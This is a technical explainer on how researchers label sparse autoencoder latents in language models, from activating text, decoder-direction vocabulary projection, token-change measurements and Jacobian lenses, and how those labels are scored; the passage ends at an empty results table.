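# Explaining dictionary latents from decoder directions and output effects, without activation examples

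## What is a dictionary latent, and how does it usually get its label?

A dictionary latent is one unit of a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that researchers train to split a language model's internal activity into simpler parts. One autoencoder can contain from about sixteen thousand to tens of millions of latents, all unlabelled after training. Before researchers can use a latent to inspect a model or change its behaviour, they need a label, which is a short description of what the latent stands for. The usual way to get one is to search a large body of text for passages that activate the latent, then have a language model summarise what those passages share. Newer methods skip the search and use either the vector that the latent adds to the model's activity or the change in the model's output when that vector is present.

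### The residual stream and the output matrix

A transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector of $d$ numbers. In Llama-3.1-8B, a mid-sized open model from Meta, $d$ is 4,096. Each vector then passes through a stack of layers that add to it, and the running vector at each token position is called the residual stream. The Transformer Circuits Thread, a series of interpretability articles from Anthropic, describes each layer as "reading" from the residual stream through a linear projection and "writing" to it by adding another linear projection back in. What a layer writes stays available to every later layer unless one of them writes something that cancels it.

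After the last layer the model normalises the residual stream vector $h$ and multiplies it by an output matrix $W_U$, which many papers call the unembedding matrix:

$$\text{logits} = W_U\,\mathrm{LayerNorm}(h)$$

The matrix has one row for each token in the vocabulary, and the dot product of that row with the normalised vector is the token's score, or logit. A higher score makes the token more likely to come next. Directions in the residual stream can therefore have a fairly plain meaning in words. For example, adding a vector that points along the row for "war" raises the score of "war".

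### The sparse autoencoder

The obvious units to label would be the model's own neurons, and early work tried exactly that. Neurons turned out to be a poor choice, because many of them respond to several unrelated things. Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*, give the example of a single neuron that fires on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The standard explanation goes by the name of superposition: a model stores more concepts than it has dimensions by giving each concept its own direction, with the directions nearly perpendicular to one another. A sparse autoencoder is an attempt to recover those directions. It takes the vector $h$ from one chosen layer and computes

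$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The encoder, on the left, produces a vector $z$ with $m$ entries, where $m$ is much larger than $d$. Entry $z_i$ is the activation of latent $i$ on that token. ReLU turns negative values into zero, so every activation is zero or positive. The decoder, on the right, builds an approximation $\hat{h}$ of the original vector by summing the columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$, each weighted by its latent's activation. Column $i$ is called the decoder direction of latent $i$. Most papers call these units "features", but "latent" is safer because it doesn't assume that every unit matches a concept.

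Training has to balance accuracy against sparsity. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, minimise the average over many tokens of

$$\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert_2^2 \;+\; \lambda \sum_i z_i \,\lVert w_i^{\text{dec}} \rVert_2$$

where $w_i^{\text{dec}}$ is the decoder direction of latent $i$. The squared error pulls $\hat{h}$ towards $h$, and the penalty, with weight $\lambda$, pushes most activations to zero. Multiplying each activation by the length of its decoder direction closes a loophole: otherwise the network could shrink the activations, lengthen the directions to compensate, and escape the penalty without becoming any sparser. Other designs get sparsity by different means. TopK autoencoders, for instance, keep the $K$ largest activations and zero the rest.

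Templeton and colleagues trained three autoencoders on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, with roughly 1, 4 and 34 million latents. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active per token. The reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance in the model's activations, but not all of it, so even a perfect set of labels would describe an approximation of what the model computes.

### What triggers a latent and what it does

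A single latent has activation $z_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i^{\text{enc}} \cdot h + b_i)$, where $w_i^{\text{enc}}$ is row $i$ of the encoder matrix and $b_i$ is the matching entry of the bias, and it contributes $z_i\,w_i^{\text{dec}}$ to the reconstruction. The encoder row determines when the latent fires, and the decoder direction determines what it writes. Training learns these vectors separately, and the loss doesn't force them to be equal. They are still loosely related, because a latent only lowers the error by firing where its decoder direction is needed in the sum. The decoder direction also affects the model's output through all the layers above, which aren't involved in training the autoencoder. What a latent does can therefore differ from what triggers it.

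*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) shows that what activates a latent can differ from how it affects the output. One latent fires mainly on sentences about competition in finance and business, but amplifying it makes the model write about war. Neither description is wrong, but combining them gives a better one: the latent promotes the idea of war in business and social settings, as in "trade war", "bidding war" or "culture war".

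In other cases the triggering text has no visible pattern. In a July 2024 blog post, the research group EleutherAI described a latent in Pythia, a family of small open models, that fires on assorted function words and punctuation marks. The tokens before them have nothing in common either. The latent's role becomes clear from the list of tokens it promotes, which begins with "her", "she" and "herself". Templeton and colleagues also test what triggers a latent separately from what it does. They check whether the concept is reliably present in the text when the latent is active, and whether intervening on the latent changes the model's behaviour in the expected way. Such an intervention is a form of steering, which means adding a latent's direction to the model's activations, or holding the latent's activation at a high value, while the model runs.

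### The usual pipeline

The standard method for labeling latents began as a way to label neurons. In 2023, researchers at OpenAI had GPT-4 read passages that activated neurons in GPT-2 and write a description of each neuron. Others soon applied the method to latents. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) turned it into an open-source pipeline with a library called Delphi.

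The pipeline starts by running the model and its autoencoder over a corpus and storing the activation of every latent on every token. Paulo and colleagues used ten million tokens of web text from RedPajama-v2, in stretches of 256 tokens. For each latent, they selected 40 activating passages of 32 tokens. An explainer, in their case Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, received the passages with the active tokens between markers and the activation strengths listed after each passage, and wrote a concise description of the pattern. In one example, the active words include "return", "retreat", "circle back" and "regression", and the explainer labeled the latent as verbs and prepositions of directional movement, often indicating a return or reversal. Finally, a scorer, also a language model, received the label and new passages and predicted which of them activate the latent.

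The label depends on which passages the explainer is given. An explainer given only the strongest activations produces concise, specific labels that fit those passages but miss much of the latent's weaker activity. If the sample is spread evenly across all strengths, the label is sometimes too broad to be informative. Paulo and colleagues found that sampling randomly from all the activating passages gave labels that applied to a wider range of text but were somewhat less accurate on the top examples. Their 32-token window also excludes patterns that only appear over longer stretches.

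Many published labels are based on less evidence than this. Neuronpedia, a public website, hosts latents from many autoencoders and their labels, which several studies use as their reference. According to Gur-Arieh and colleagues, its pipeline gives the explainer the five top-activating sentences for a latent, taken from a sample of 25,000 sequences of 128 tokens each, or 3.2 million tokens.

### Where activating text falls short

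A label based on activation examples depends on the text used to collect them. Paulo and colleagues ran a dictionary of 131,000 latents for Google's Gemma 2 9B over ten million tokens and found that in an average layer 15% of latents never fired and 30% fired at most 200 times. When they used stretches of 1,024 tokens, the length used to train the autoencoder, the share that never fired fell to 5%. With the original, shorter stretches but text closer to the training data, it fell to 1%. Whether a latent counts as "dead" therefore depends partly on the text, and a latent that never fires on that text gets no label. The choice of text also affects the labels of latents that do fire, though less severely. Gur-Arieh and colleagues cite earlier work in which different datasets led to inconsistent descriptions of the same unit.

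Many existing labels are also poor. In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) inspected by hand 200 random latents from one layer of Gemma 3 27B, along with their Neuronpedia labels. For 155 of them, the top passages had no coherent pattern. The label was accurate for 23 of the other 45, so only 11.5% of the sample had both a clear pattern and a correct label. These latents all come from one large dictionary, and other layers or models may well do better. But most of the shortfall came from latents whose passages had no shared pattern, and a better summary of the same passages can't fix that. Some of these latents may have a clear effect on the output, as the Pythia latent did, but we can't tell which from the passages.

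Paulo and colleagues examined what is lost when latents are labeled without considering their output effects. They had an explainer write a second set of labels from the effects of steering, and scored each label by how much the steered text raised the probability a scorer model gave it. For latents in layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B, this intervention score had a slight negative correlation with the score of the ordinary, passage-based label. On average, the latents that seemed least interpretable from activating text were slightly easier to describe by their effects on output. One of them makes the model produce words related to reputation. It fires wherever such words are likely to come next, and to describe that as a pattern in the text, an explainer would have to reproduce much of the model's own computation.

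Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) object in *DECODE* that language models both write and grade the labels, with no true label to check against. They add that a low score can mean either that the explainer missed a real pattern or that the autoencoder produced a latent with no pattern to find. For a LessWrong post, *automating interpretability with agents 2*, interpretability researchers wrote labels by hand, with steering and prompt tests available. Their labels scored 58%, against 84% for Delphi and 82% for an automated agent. The post presents this as weak evidence that the quality of the latents limits the scores. The researchers may also have used steering results to describe effects on the output, which scores based on activating text don't reward.

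### How researchers score a label

No true labels are available, so researchers test a label by what another model can do with it. In *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, Feldhus and Kopf (2025) survey the many measures in use and conclude that most still test only whether a label correlates with a unit's activity, not whether it captures the unit's causal effect. Each measure also has its own bias, so a method can score well on one and badly on another for reasons that have little to do with the quality of its labels.

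An example from EleutherAI illustrates the biases. A latent fires on the word "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word 'stop'" is too broad, because it covers a lot of other text as well as all the activating text. The label "'stop' after 'don't'" is accurate but too narrow, because it misses the half of the cases where "stop" follows "won't".

The simulation score is the oldest measure. A language model, called the simulator, reads the label and a passage and predicts the latent's activation on each token. The score is the Pearson correlation between the predicted and real activations. For the "stop" latent, the simulator should predict a high value on "stop" in "don't stop now" and zero on the other words. Researchers usually compute the score on passages where the latent is active, so the broad label does well because the simulator predicts a high value on every "stop" and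 is nearly always right. Scores also tend to be low. Feldhus and Kopf report that only about 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons in OpenAI's original study reached 0.8.

For the detection score, the judge reads the label and decides whether each passage in a mixed set activates the latent. A judge with the correct "stop" label should accept "I won't stop" and reject a paragraph about gardening. Detection takes far less compute than simulation and can cover weak activations as well as strong ones. It is also easier to score well on, because the judge never has to find the active token. Detection is a weak test when the non-activating passages come at random from a corpus, because hardly any will contain the word "stop" and the broad label will separate the two groups almost perfectly. Fuzzing, a related method, marks particular tokens in each passage and asks the judge whether the marks are in the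 right place.

Paulo and colleagues compared these scores with human opinion by having people rate 81 labels against passages. The rank correlation with the human ratings was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. This is decent support for the scores, but only as measures of how well a label fits the text on which a latent fires, because that is what the raters judged.

The generation hit rate tests the label in the opposite direction. A language model writes new texts to fit the label, and the score is the share of those texts that activate the latent at all. If eight of ten texts written for the label "'stop' after 'don't'" activate the latent, the hit rate is 80%. A narrow label like this one scores well even if it misses other contexts that activate the latent, such as "won't stop", because the generated texts never include them. A latent that fires on much ordinary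 text will also score well with almost any label. Pepper, McKenzie and colleagues (2026) use both measures in *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts* and note that they can disagree for similar reasons. A broad label may fit many activating passages but lead to few generated texts that activate the latent, while a precise label may lead to texts that activate it strongly but still miss valid contexts. They also report coverage, the share of latents that at least one generated text activates.

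Gur-Arieh and colleagues designed two scores, one for each side of a latent. For the input score, a language model writes five sentences that should activate the latent according to its label and five unrelated ones. They then take the latent's highest activation on any token in each sentence. The label passes if the average of these values is higher for the fitting sentences than for the unrelated ones, and the input score is the share of labels that pass. For example, sentences such as "please don't stop" should activate the "stop" latent much more strongly than sentences about the weather.

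The unrelated sentences protect the input score against latents that fire on everything, but the pass mark is low. Gur-Arieh and colleagues acknowledge that a tiny margin counts as much as a huge one. A meaningless label for a frequently active latent should therefore pass about half the time by luck, while one for a rarely active latent will usually fail because both averages are zero. Long labels also have an advantage, because the sentence writer is told to use the label's words literally and each extra specific word is another chance to hit an activating token.

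The output score takes more steps to compute. The experimenters give the model three open-ended openings, such as "I think", and let it write up to 25 tokens while they hold the latent at a fixed activation. They do this at two positive and two negative levels, which gives twelve short texts. They then make two more sets the same way, each with a different random latent. A judge model reads the label and all three sets and picks the set that fits the label. The output score is the share of labels for which it picks correctly, so random guessing would score about one third. For the trade-war latent, a judge given the label "war and conflict" should pick the set full of battles.

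Holding every latent at the same numerical value would not be a fair test, since some latents barely disturb the model at a value where others wreck it. The experimenters therefore match the size of the disturbance, which they measure by the KL divergence between the model's ordinary next-token probabilities $p$ and its probabilities $q$ under steering:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\Vert\, q) = \sum_t p(t)\,\log\frac{p(t)}{q(t)}$$

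The sum runs over all tokens $t$ in the vocabulary, and the divergence is zero when steering changes nothing. For each latent, they look for the activation values that bring the divergence, averaged over the openings, to 0.25 and 0.5. When they tried targets of 0.5 and 1 on 800 latents, the scores were similar, but the text degenerated more.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues call the output score fairly noisy, and some of the noise probably arises because half of the texts come from pushing the latent in the negative direction. The researchers compared the judge with three human annotators on 100 latents, and it passed a statistical test for whether a model can stand in for human annotators. The judge chooses among three sets of texts, two of which come from random latents, so a label only has to fit the right set better than two arbitrary topics, and even a vague label can succeed. The judge also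 has instructions to look for the literal words of the label, which favors labels that list the tokens a latent promotes, much as the input-side score favors labels made from activating text.

### Why agreement with an existing label proves little

The easiest way to test a new label is to compare it with an existing one. A judge model classifies whether the new label matches a reference label, which normally comes from activating text. Meng and colleagues call the share of matches Reference Agreement. Their criteria for a match are lenient and include synonyms, strong overlap, direct association, and cases where one concept contains the other. For example, "the word 'stop'" would presumably match "'stop' after 'don't' or 'won't'". *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses a graded version, with scores from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25.

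A new label gets the highest agreement score by repeating the reference, so the measure can't show that a label is better than the reference. If the reference is wrong, a correct label counts as an error. If the reference is right but describes only the trigger, a label that correctly names the effect also counts as an error. For example, the better half of "trade war" scores lower because it doesn't mention business.

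Agreement with existing labels can be a poor measure of a label's quality. Li and colleagues trained language models to describe latents of Llama-3.1-8B, with Neuronpedia labels as the reference. The best trained explainers score about 76 on agreement, where the reference labels score 100 by construction. On simulation, which tests labels against what the latents actually do on text, the new labels are level with or slightly better than the reference labels, at about 45 compared with 43.3 (scores times 100).

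Meng and colleagues state that their measure does not establish correctness. To make it more trustworthy, they keep only test latents whose reference label passes a quality filter, which removes many of the wrong references. The test therefore leaves out latents with bad labels or no clear pattern in their passages, for which a new method would be most useful. Even among the latents that pass, agreement with the reference can hide an improvement. For one of them, Neuronpedia's label is "lasting, enduring, eternal states", while the trained model produced "forever". The strongest token in the activating passages is "forever" every time, so the new label is plainly better, but the measure can count it as a match at most.

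### Three ways to skip the corpus

Vocabulary projection multiplies the decoder direction by the output matrix and bases the label on the tokens with the highest and lowest scores. Token change runs the model on a few short, arbitrary prompts with the latent held at a high value and records which token scores change most. Self-explanation inserts the decoder direction at a placeholder in a prompt that asks for its meaning, and a language model writes the description. That model may have extra training for the task.

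## How can the tokens a latent promotes be found?

Researchers can calculate the tokens a latent promotes from the model's weights, using vocabulary projection, or measure them by running the model, using token change. Both methods give a list of tokens, which an explainer then turns into a label. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe both methods, but the arithmetic behind vocabulary projection predates their work.

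In 2020 the blogger nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens, which multiplies the residual stream at a middle layer of a GPT model by the output matrix, as if no layers remained. The result is a rough guess at the next token. In papers from 2021 and 2022, Geva and colleagues applied the same multiplication to vectors stored in the weights of a transformer's feed-forward layers. They described these layers as key-value memories, in which a key detects a pattern in the input and the matching value vector promotes a concept, which appears as a group of related, high-scoring tokens. In *Understanding SAE Features with the Logit Lens*, Bloom and Lin (2024) applied the multiplication to the decoder directions of a sparse autoencoder for GPT-2 small.

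### Vocabulary projection

The calculation takes the decoder direction of latent $i$, applies the model's final normalisation to it, and multiplies the result by the output matrix:

$$s = W_U\,\mathrm{LayerNorm}(w_i^{\text{dec}})$$

The vector $s$ has one score for each token in the vocabulary. Gur-Arieh and colleagues sort the scores and give the 50 highest and 50 lowest tokens to GPT-4o mini. In the prompt, they warn that the list may include noise such as symbols and programming jargon, and ask for one specific sentence on the theme that the most relevant tokens share. They tried several other prompts, some with worked examples, and saw no significant improvement.

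A toy model with a three-dimensional residual stream and five tokens illustrates the steps. Suppose the decoder direction is $(0.7, -0.5, 0.1)$ and the final normalisation divides a vector by its root mean square. The squared entries average 0.25, so the root mean square is 0.5 and the normalised direction is $(1.4, -1.0, 0.2)$. Each token's score is the dot product of this vector with the token's row in the output matrix. The row for "ice" is $(2, -1, 0)$, so its score is $2 \times 1.4 + (-1) \times (-1.0) + 0 \times 0.2 = 3.8$.

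| Token | Row of the output matrix | Score |
|---|---|---|
| ice | (2, −1, 0) | 3.8 |
| frozen | (1, −1, 2) | 2.8 |
| the | (0, 0, 1) | 0.2 |
| ticket | (0, 1, 1) | −0.8 |
| desert | (−1, 1, 0) | −2.4 |

An explainer that receives "ice" and "frozen" as promoted tokens and "desert" as a suppressed one might write the label "ice and freezing conditions".

Real lists are messier. On Neuronpedia, one layer-1 latent has the label "the word 'clamp' or variations of it". Its top token is "clamp", with a score of 1.50, compared with 0.87 for "downs" and 0.86 for "wrench". Some of the others look like pieces of related words, such as "amped", which could complete "clamped". The tokens "isconsin", "cloth", "living" and "sweet", at the other end of the list, have no evident connection to clamps or to one another.

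### The direct effect and what it leaves out

The projection works because layers add to the residual stream. The vector that reaches the output matrix is the vector at the latent's own layer plus everything that later layers write:

$$h_{\text{final}} = h + \sum_{\text{later layers}} \text{writes}$$

If latent $i$ is active, $h$ contains the term $z_i\,w_i^{\text{dec}}$, and the sum carries that term to the end unchanged. Many recent models use a final normalisation that *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) writes as $N(x) = \Gamma x / r(x)$, where $\Gamma$ is a diagonal matrix of learned gains and $r(x)$ is the root mean square of $x$. With $u_t$ for the output row of token $t$, the latent's direct contribution to that token's score is

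$$\frac{z_i}{r(h_{\text{final}})}\;u_t^{\top}\,\Gamma\,w_i^{\text{dec}}$$

The fraction at the front is positive and the same for every token, so it changes the size of the contributions but not their order. Vocabulary projection replaces this fraction with $1/r(w_i^{\text{dec}})$. In the toy model, suppose the latent has activation 5 and the final vector has a root mean square of 10. The latent then adds $5 \times 1.9 / 10 = 0.95$ to the score of "ice" and subtracts 0.6 from the score of "desert". The increase multiplies the odds of "ice", relative to a token whose score doesn't change, by $e^{0.95}$, or about 2.6.

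Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, point out that normalising one latent alone is an approximation, because the model normalises the whole residual stream at once. This doesn't harm the ranking, but the scores don't measure how strongly the latent acts in a real run. Models such as GPT-2 also add a learned bias after normalising, and this bias favours the same tokens for every latent. In a LessWrong post, *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2*, the bias term's contribution to each token's score correlated at 0.66 with the log of the token's frequency. Unless researchers leave the bias out, it will rank common tokens higher in every latent's list.

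The formula omits the response of the later layers. A feed-forward layer may detect the latent's direction and write a quite different vector, which may affect the output more than the latent's own. Suppose a later layer of the toy model writes $(-8, 8, 0)$ for every unit in the third coordinate. At activation 5 the latent adds $(3.5, -2.5, 0.5)$, and the later layer responds with $(-4, 4, 0)$. The total is $(-0.5, 1.5, 0.5)$, which lowers the score of "ice" by 0.25 and raises that of "desert" by 0.2. These changes have the opposite signs to those the projection gives, even though it is correct about the direct effect.

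Latents can also act indirectly through attention layers, which move information between token positions. Each attention head computes a query and a key from the vector at every position, and a position takes in the most information from earlier positions whose keys match its query. A latent can change a query or a key without promoting any token, so a list of promoted tokens would miss this effect. To find such latents, Liu and Deng multiplied decoder directions by the query and key matrices of the next layer. They then switched the latents off on real text and compared the change in attention with the change from switching off other latents active at the same position. The median ratio of the first change to the second was between 43 and 2,161 for latents that act through queries, and between 9 and 37 for latents that act through keys.

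Liu and Deng also tested whether the direct effect predicts what happens in a full run of the model. They chose latents whose top tokens form a coherent group, ran the model on the passage that activates each one most, and switched the latent off at its peak. Across 16 layers of Gemma 2 9B and Llama-3.1-8B, the score of the latent's top token moved by a median of 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the layer. When they instead switched off a latent without coherent top tokens, the same token's score moved by a median of at most 0.13. The comparison favors the first latent, because there was no particular reason to expect the second latent to affect that token. Liu and Deng also matched the pairs by the length of the decoder direction rather than by activation, and used a passage where the first latent is at its strongest. But a shift of 0.8 or more is large for a single latent, which suggests that a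 coherent list of top tokens usually identifies tokens the latent affects.

### Decoder or encoder, output or input

A latent has an encoder vector as well as a decoder direction, and a model has an input embedding matrix as well as an output matrix, so there are four possible projections. Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared them by generating labels from each and computing the input score. Their first test used 64 latents from Llama-3.1-8B, 52 from Gemma 2 2B and 24 from GPT-2 small. These are the input scores for Llama and GPT-2, with 95% confidence intervals from resampling:

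| Projection | Llama-3.1-8B | GPT-2 small |
|---|---|---|
| Decoder, output matrix | 27% (17–39) | 29% (12–50) |
| Encoder, output matrix | 14% (6–25) | 25% (12–46) |
| Decoder, input embeddings | 20% (11–31) | 25% (8–46) |
| Encoder, input embeddings | 16% (8–27) | 21% (8–42) |

The decoder with the output matrix comes first in both columns, but with so few latents all the intervals overlap. A second test kept the decoder and compared only the two matrices, on 260 latents from Gemma, 320 from Llama and 120 from GPT-2:

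| Projection | Gemma 2 2B | Llama-3.1-8B | GPT-2 small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoder, output matrix | 41% (35–47) | 14% (11–19) | 20% (13–28) |
| Decoder, input embeddings | 37% (31–43) | 12% (8–16) | 13% (8–21) |

The output matrix scores higher for all three models, again with overlapping intervals. But Gemma 2 and GPT-2 use the same matrix for input and output (tied embeddings), so their two projections can differ only in how they handle the final normalisation, and much of the gap for these models is probably noise in the explainer and the score. Llama is the only one of the three with separate matrices, and its gap is two percentage points. Llama's score for the same method also fell from 27% to 14% between the two tests, which gives some idea of how much the choice of latents affects the score.

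The tests are also odd because Gur-Arieh and colleagues chose the variant by a score for what activates a latent, although vocabulary projection is meant to describe what the latent does to the output. The derivation above is a better reason to use the decoder and the output matrix, because a latent acts on the next token through these vectors. Projecting the encoder vector onto the input embeddings shows which input tokens turn the latent on, so Liu and Deng keep both projections. In Llama, the readable projection is the encoder's in early layers and the decoder's in later ones.

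### Token change

Token change gets at the indirect effects by letting the later layers run. Gur-Arieh and colleagues take 32 random passages of 32 tokens from The Pile, a public collection of text, and run the model on them normally. At each of the 1,024 positions they record the score of every token in the vocabulary. They run the same passages again with the latent's activation held at a high value $m$, subtract the first set of scores from the second, and average over all positions:

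$$\Delta_t = \frac{1}{1024}\sum_{p}\Big[\text{logit}_t(p \mid z_i = m) - \text{logit}_t(p)\Big]$$

The explainer receives the top 20 and bottom 20 tokens in this ranking. Unlike the standard pipeline, the method doesn't need passages that activate the latent, because the experimenters set the activation themselves. In the toy model where a later layer reversed the effect, token change would correctly rank "desert" above "ice".

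Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe vocabulary projection as correlative and token change as causal, but the labels they produce are often similar. For one latent in layer 21 of Gemma 2 2B, both methods led to labels about birdwatching and ornithology. For another, in layer 19, vocabulary projection gave days, weeks, weekends and months. Token change also gave weeks and weekends, but added "programming or markup elements", which looks like noise from the token list.

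Averaging over random text can hide a latent's effect when that effect depends on context. If a latent promotes "war" only after words such as "trade" or "bidding", few of the 1,024 positions will show the effect, and the average may be close to zero. Latents that act through attention have the same problem, since their effect depends on what the earlier positions contain. Choosing passages that would show the effect requires some idea of what the latent does, which the method is supposed to find out.

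### How the clamping value changes the list

The result depends heavily on the value $m$, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues give no rule for choosing it in token change. If $m$ is too low, the clamp may not trigger a response in later layers that occurs only above some threshold. On passages where the latent's activation is already above $m$, the clamp even lowers it.

Too high a value brings a less obvious problem. Each layer normalises the residual stream before using it, so there is a limit to how much a layer can write, however large $m$ becomes. The latent's own contribution, $m\,w_i^{\text{dec}}$, has no such limit. As $m$ grows, this term swamps everything else, and after the final normalisation the output approaches the scores from vocabulary projection. The measured change is then

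$$\Delta_t \;\to\; s_t - \overline{\text{logit}}_t$$

where the last term is the token's average score in the normal run. At this extreme, token change no longer contains the indirect effects that were the reason for running the model. It also picks up an error that vocabulary projection doesn't have, because tokens with a high normal score appear suppressed and tokens with a low one appear promoted. In the toy model, suppose "the" normally scores 6 and "desert" normally scores −3. Their changes approach −5.8 and +0.6, so "the" seems to be strongly suppressed and "desert" slightly promoted, although the latent's direct effect is to raise "the" a little and lower "desert".

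No sensible experiment reaches this limit, but any value of $m$ far above a latent's normal range moves the list towards it. The two methods may give such similar labels for this reason, or because direct effects dominate for many latents. Running token change at several values of $m$ would help distinguish these explanations, since a list that reflects indirect effects should change as $m$ rises. Using a single value for all latents is also hard to defend, since latents differ in how strongly they disturb the model. Choosing values by KL divergence, as Gur-Arieh and colleagues do for the output score, would make token-change lists easier to compare but require more runs.

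### Why early layers are hard to read

Vocabulary projection works worst for latents in early layers, where Gur-Arieh and colleagues also found its lowest output scores. *U-Space* (2026) explains that the logit lens, by multiplying a vector directly by the output matrix, implicitly treats all the remaining layers as the identity, as if they passed the vector on unchanged. This is reasonable near the end of the model, where few layers remain and each adds only a little. But an early latent has dozens of layers after it, and much of what it writes is intermediate information for those layers to use. The output matrix has no rows for this information, so the projection returns whichever tokens happen to lie closest.

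In a model with tied embeddings, an early latent can have a readable list of top tokens that reflects the token it detects rather than the tokens it helps predict. The residual stream in the first layers is still close to the embedding of the current token, so a latent that detects "clamp" may have a decoder direction near the embedding of "clamp". If it does, "clamp" will top the list, because the output matrix is the same as the embedding matrix. The layer-1 latent on Neuronpedia that fires on "clamp" and apparently promotes "clamp" may be an example, since a word seldom follows itself in ordinary text.

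Liu and Deng's results fit this account. They found many latents with coherent promoted tokens in the early layers of Gemma 2, which has tied embeddings, and almost none in the early layers of Llama-3.1-8B, which doesn't. Switching off such latents in layer 5 of Gemma 2 9B changed the top token's score by a median of 1.4. But Liu and Deng measured only the size of the change, not its sign, so these latents could have been lowering the score of the token they detect.

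A newer method replaces the identity with an average of what the later layers do. Gurnee and colleagues (2026) introduced this "Jacobian lens" in an article from Anthropic, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The Jacobian is the matrix that says how much each entry of the final residual stream changes in response to a small change in each entry at layer $\ell$. They average it over a thousand prompts, and over the effects on the current position $t$ and all later positions $t'$:

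$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t$$

To read a decoder direction, one multiplies it by $J_\ell$, then applies the final normalisation and the output matrix. If $J_\ell$ is the identity, this is ordinary vocabulary projection. A single matrix serves every latent in a layer, so the extra computation per latent is small. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) uses the lens similarly, to list the highest- and lowest-scoring tokens for a direction. The lens includes indirect effects, but it measures only the average response to a small push. Like token change, it can miss effects that occur in only a few contexts or that cancel out across contexts.

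On Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gurnee and colleagues found that the Jacobian lens and the logit lens agree closely in the last several layers. The Jacobian lens remains readable in earlier layers, though not in roughly the first third of the model. Replications have had mixed results. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* reports reproducing the article's core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model from Alibaba. The LessWrong post on GPT-2 found that the logit lens ranked the correct answer higher in all 11 layers than a Jacobian lens fitted on 150 text sequences. GPT-2 is small and old, so this result may not apply to current models, but it shows that the correction isn't guaranteed to help. *U-Space* describes a later variant, the R-lens, which limits the build-up of errors in the calculation and gives clearer readings of early layers. All these comparisons concern the model's whole activation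 vector at a position, so they are only indirect evidence about labels for latents.

### What the explainer receives

Even an accurate ranking can lead to a bad label if the explainer is given the wrong part of it. Gur-Arieh and colleagues combine the promoted and suppressed tokens without telling the explainer which are which, which they say they did for simplicity. Often this just adds noise. Bloom and Lin note that it is generally rare for both ends of the ranking to be interpretable, and the "clamp" latent is typical in having a meaningful top and a random-looking bottom. With 50 tokens from each end, half of the explainer's evidence may be irrelevant.

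A list that mixes promoted and suppressed tokens can be more misleading when the suppressed tokens make sense. Bloom and Lin describe a latent in GPT-2 small that raises the scores of "Mr" and men's names, and whose ten lowest tokens are mostly female-related words. From a mixed list, an explainer would probably conclude that the latent is about gender. That is true but omits the direction of the effect, which someone needs to know before steering with the latent. In the toy example, an explainer given "ice", "frozen" and "desert" in a single list might answer "extreme climates".

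The output score is unlikely to detect this mistake. The judge receives texts from pushing the latent in both directions, so a label that blends the two can fit the set well. A simple remedy is to give the explainer separate lists of promoted and suppressed tokens, or to leave out the suppressed tokens. For the Pythia latent that promotes "her" and "she", EleutherAI gave the explainer the top tokens and the activating text, without the suppressed tokens, and the explainer identified the pattern.

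A fixed-length list of tokens can also miss a pattern that runs through the whole vocabulary. One latent that Bloom and Lin examined raises the scores of tokens that don't begin with a space and lowers the scores of those that do. This is clear in a plot of all the scores but hard to spot in a short list of the highest and lowest. The top tokens for another latent suggested that it promotes pairs of capital letters after a space, but the full distribution showed that it promotes tokens in capitals generally.

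Bloom and Lin use a statistical test from systems biology to check whether a ready-made set of tokens ranks unusually high or low in the latent's full ranking of tokens. With sets based on parts of speech, for example, they found a latent that promotes verbs ending in "-ing". The test uses the whole ranking, but someone has to think of the right set beforehand. The sets may also contain errors, as when the automatic tagger that supplied the "-ing" verbs included "Viking" and "String".

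## How do labels from promoted tokens compare with labels from activating text?

Labels made from promoted tokens are worse than labels made from activating text at predicting what triggers a latent. They are better at predicting the latent's effect on the output, but only in some models. Most of the evidence comes from Gur-Arieh and colleagues, who scored both kinds of label on 9,600 latents from three models. They also found that labels made from both kinds of evidence together were usually better than labels made from either alone.

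### The experiment

The sample contains 4,160 latents from Gemma 2 2B, 2,560 from Llama-3.1-8B and 2,880 from GPT-2 small. The researchers used published dictionaries of 16,000 to 128,000 latents each and drew 40 latents at random from every dictionary at every layer. Some dictionaries split up the residual stream, while others split up the output of a single feed-forward (MLP) layer, and the results for these two groups differ a lot.

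The activating-text labels came from Neuronpedia, which used GPT-4o mini as the explainer, as the token methods did. To check that this was a fair baseline, the researchers wrote their own activating-text labels for 1,080 latents and got an input score of 48%, compared with 46% for Neuronpedia's. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote the test sentences for the input score, and GPT-4o mini was the judge for the output score.

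The baseline is a minimal version of the standard pipeline, using only five sentences per latent, and a better version would probably score a little higher. The researchers also tested labels from Transluce, a research organisation, on 2,560 individual neurons of Llama-3.1-8B Instruct. Transluce generates several candidate labels from activating text and keeps the one with the best simulation score. Its labels raised the input score from 85.6% to 89.8% and the output score from 36.9% to 39.0%.

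### Scores for triggers

These are the input scores for latents, in percent. In the last column, the explainer received the tokens from both vocabulary projection and token change. The 95% intervals extend about three points or less in each direction.

| Latents | Activating text | Vocabulary projection | Token change | Both token lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
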